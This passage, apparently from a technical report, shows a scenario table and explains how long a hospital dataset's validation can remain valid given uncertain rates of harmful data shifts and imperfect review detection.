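| 0.4 harmful shifts a year | 3 years | 9 months | 9 months |
| Reviews can reveal 90% of shifts | 3 years | 4.75 years | 3 years |
| Reviews can reveal 60% of shifts | 3 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Monthly reviews | 3 years | 3.2 years | 3 years |
| Unnoticed invalidity of at most 5% | 3 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

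Favourable changes extend the validity period by at most six months, because the other limit soon applies instead, while unfavourable changes can shorten it by well over a year. The yearly losses of 0.034 and 0.006 are the ends of the earlier 95% range, so even five yearly tests leave the first limit uncertain.

The table also assumes that a review always catches the kinds of shift it can detect. If the chance of catching one is only 50% each quarter, these shifts go unnoticed for longer. Unnoticed invalidity then reaches about 10% with renewal every 2.5 years, and the 7% limit allows a validity period of only about 15 months.

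The rate of harmful shifts is the hardest figure to establish. If the hospital finds two in ten years of its history, the estimated rate is 0.2 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.72 a year, assuming shifts occur independently at a constant rate. At the lower end, unnoticed shifts hardly matter and the period is three years. At the upper end, the shifts that quarterly reviews can reveal would be enough to leave the dataset invalid without anyone noticing for 7.2% of the time, so no renewal schedule longer than the interval between reviews could meet the limit. The hospital could narrow the range by pooling its history with that of similar hospitals, and it should recalculate the period whenever a review finds another harmful shift.
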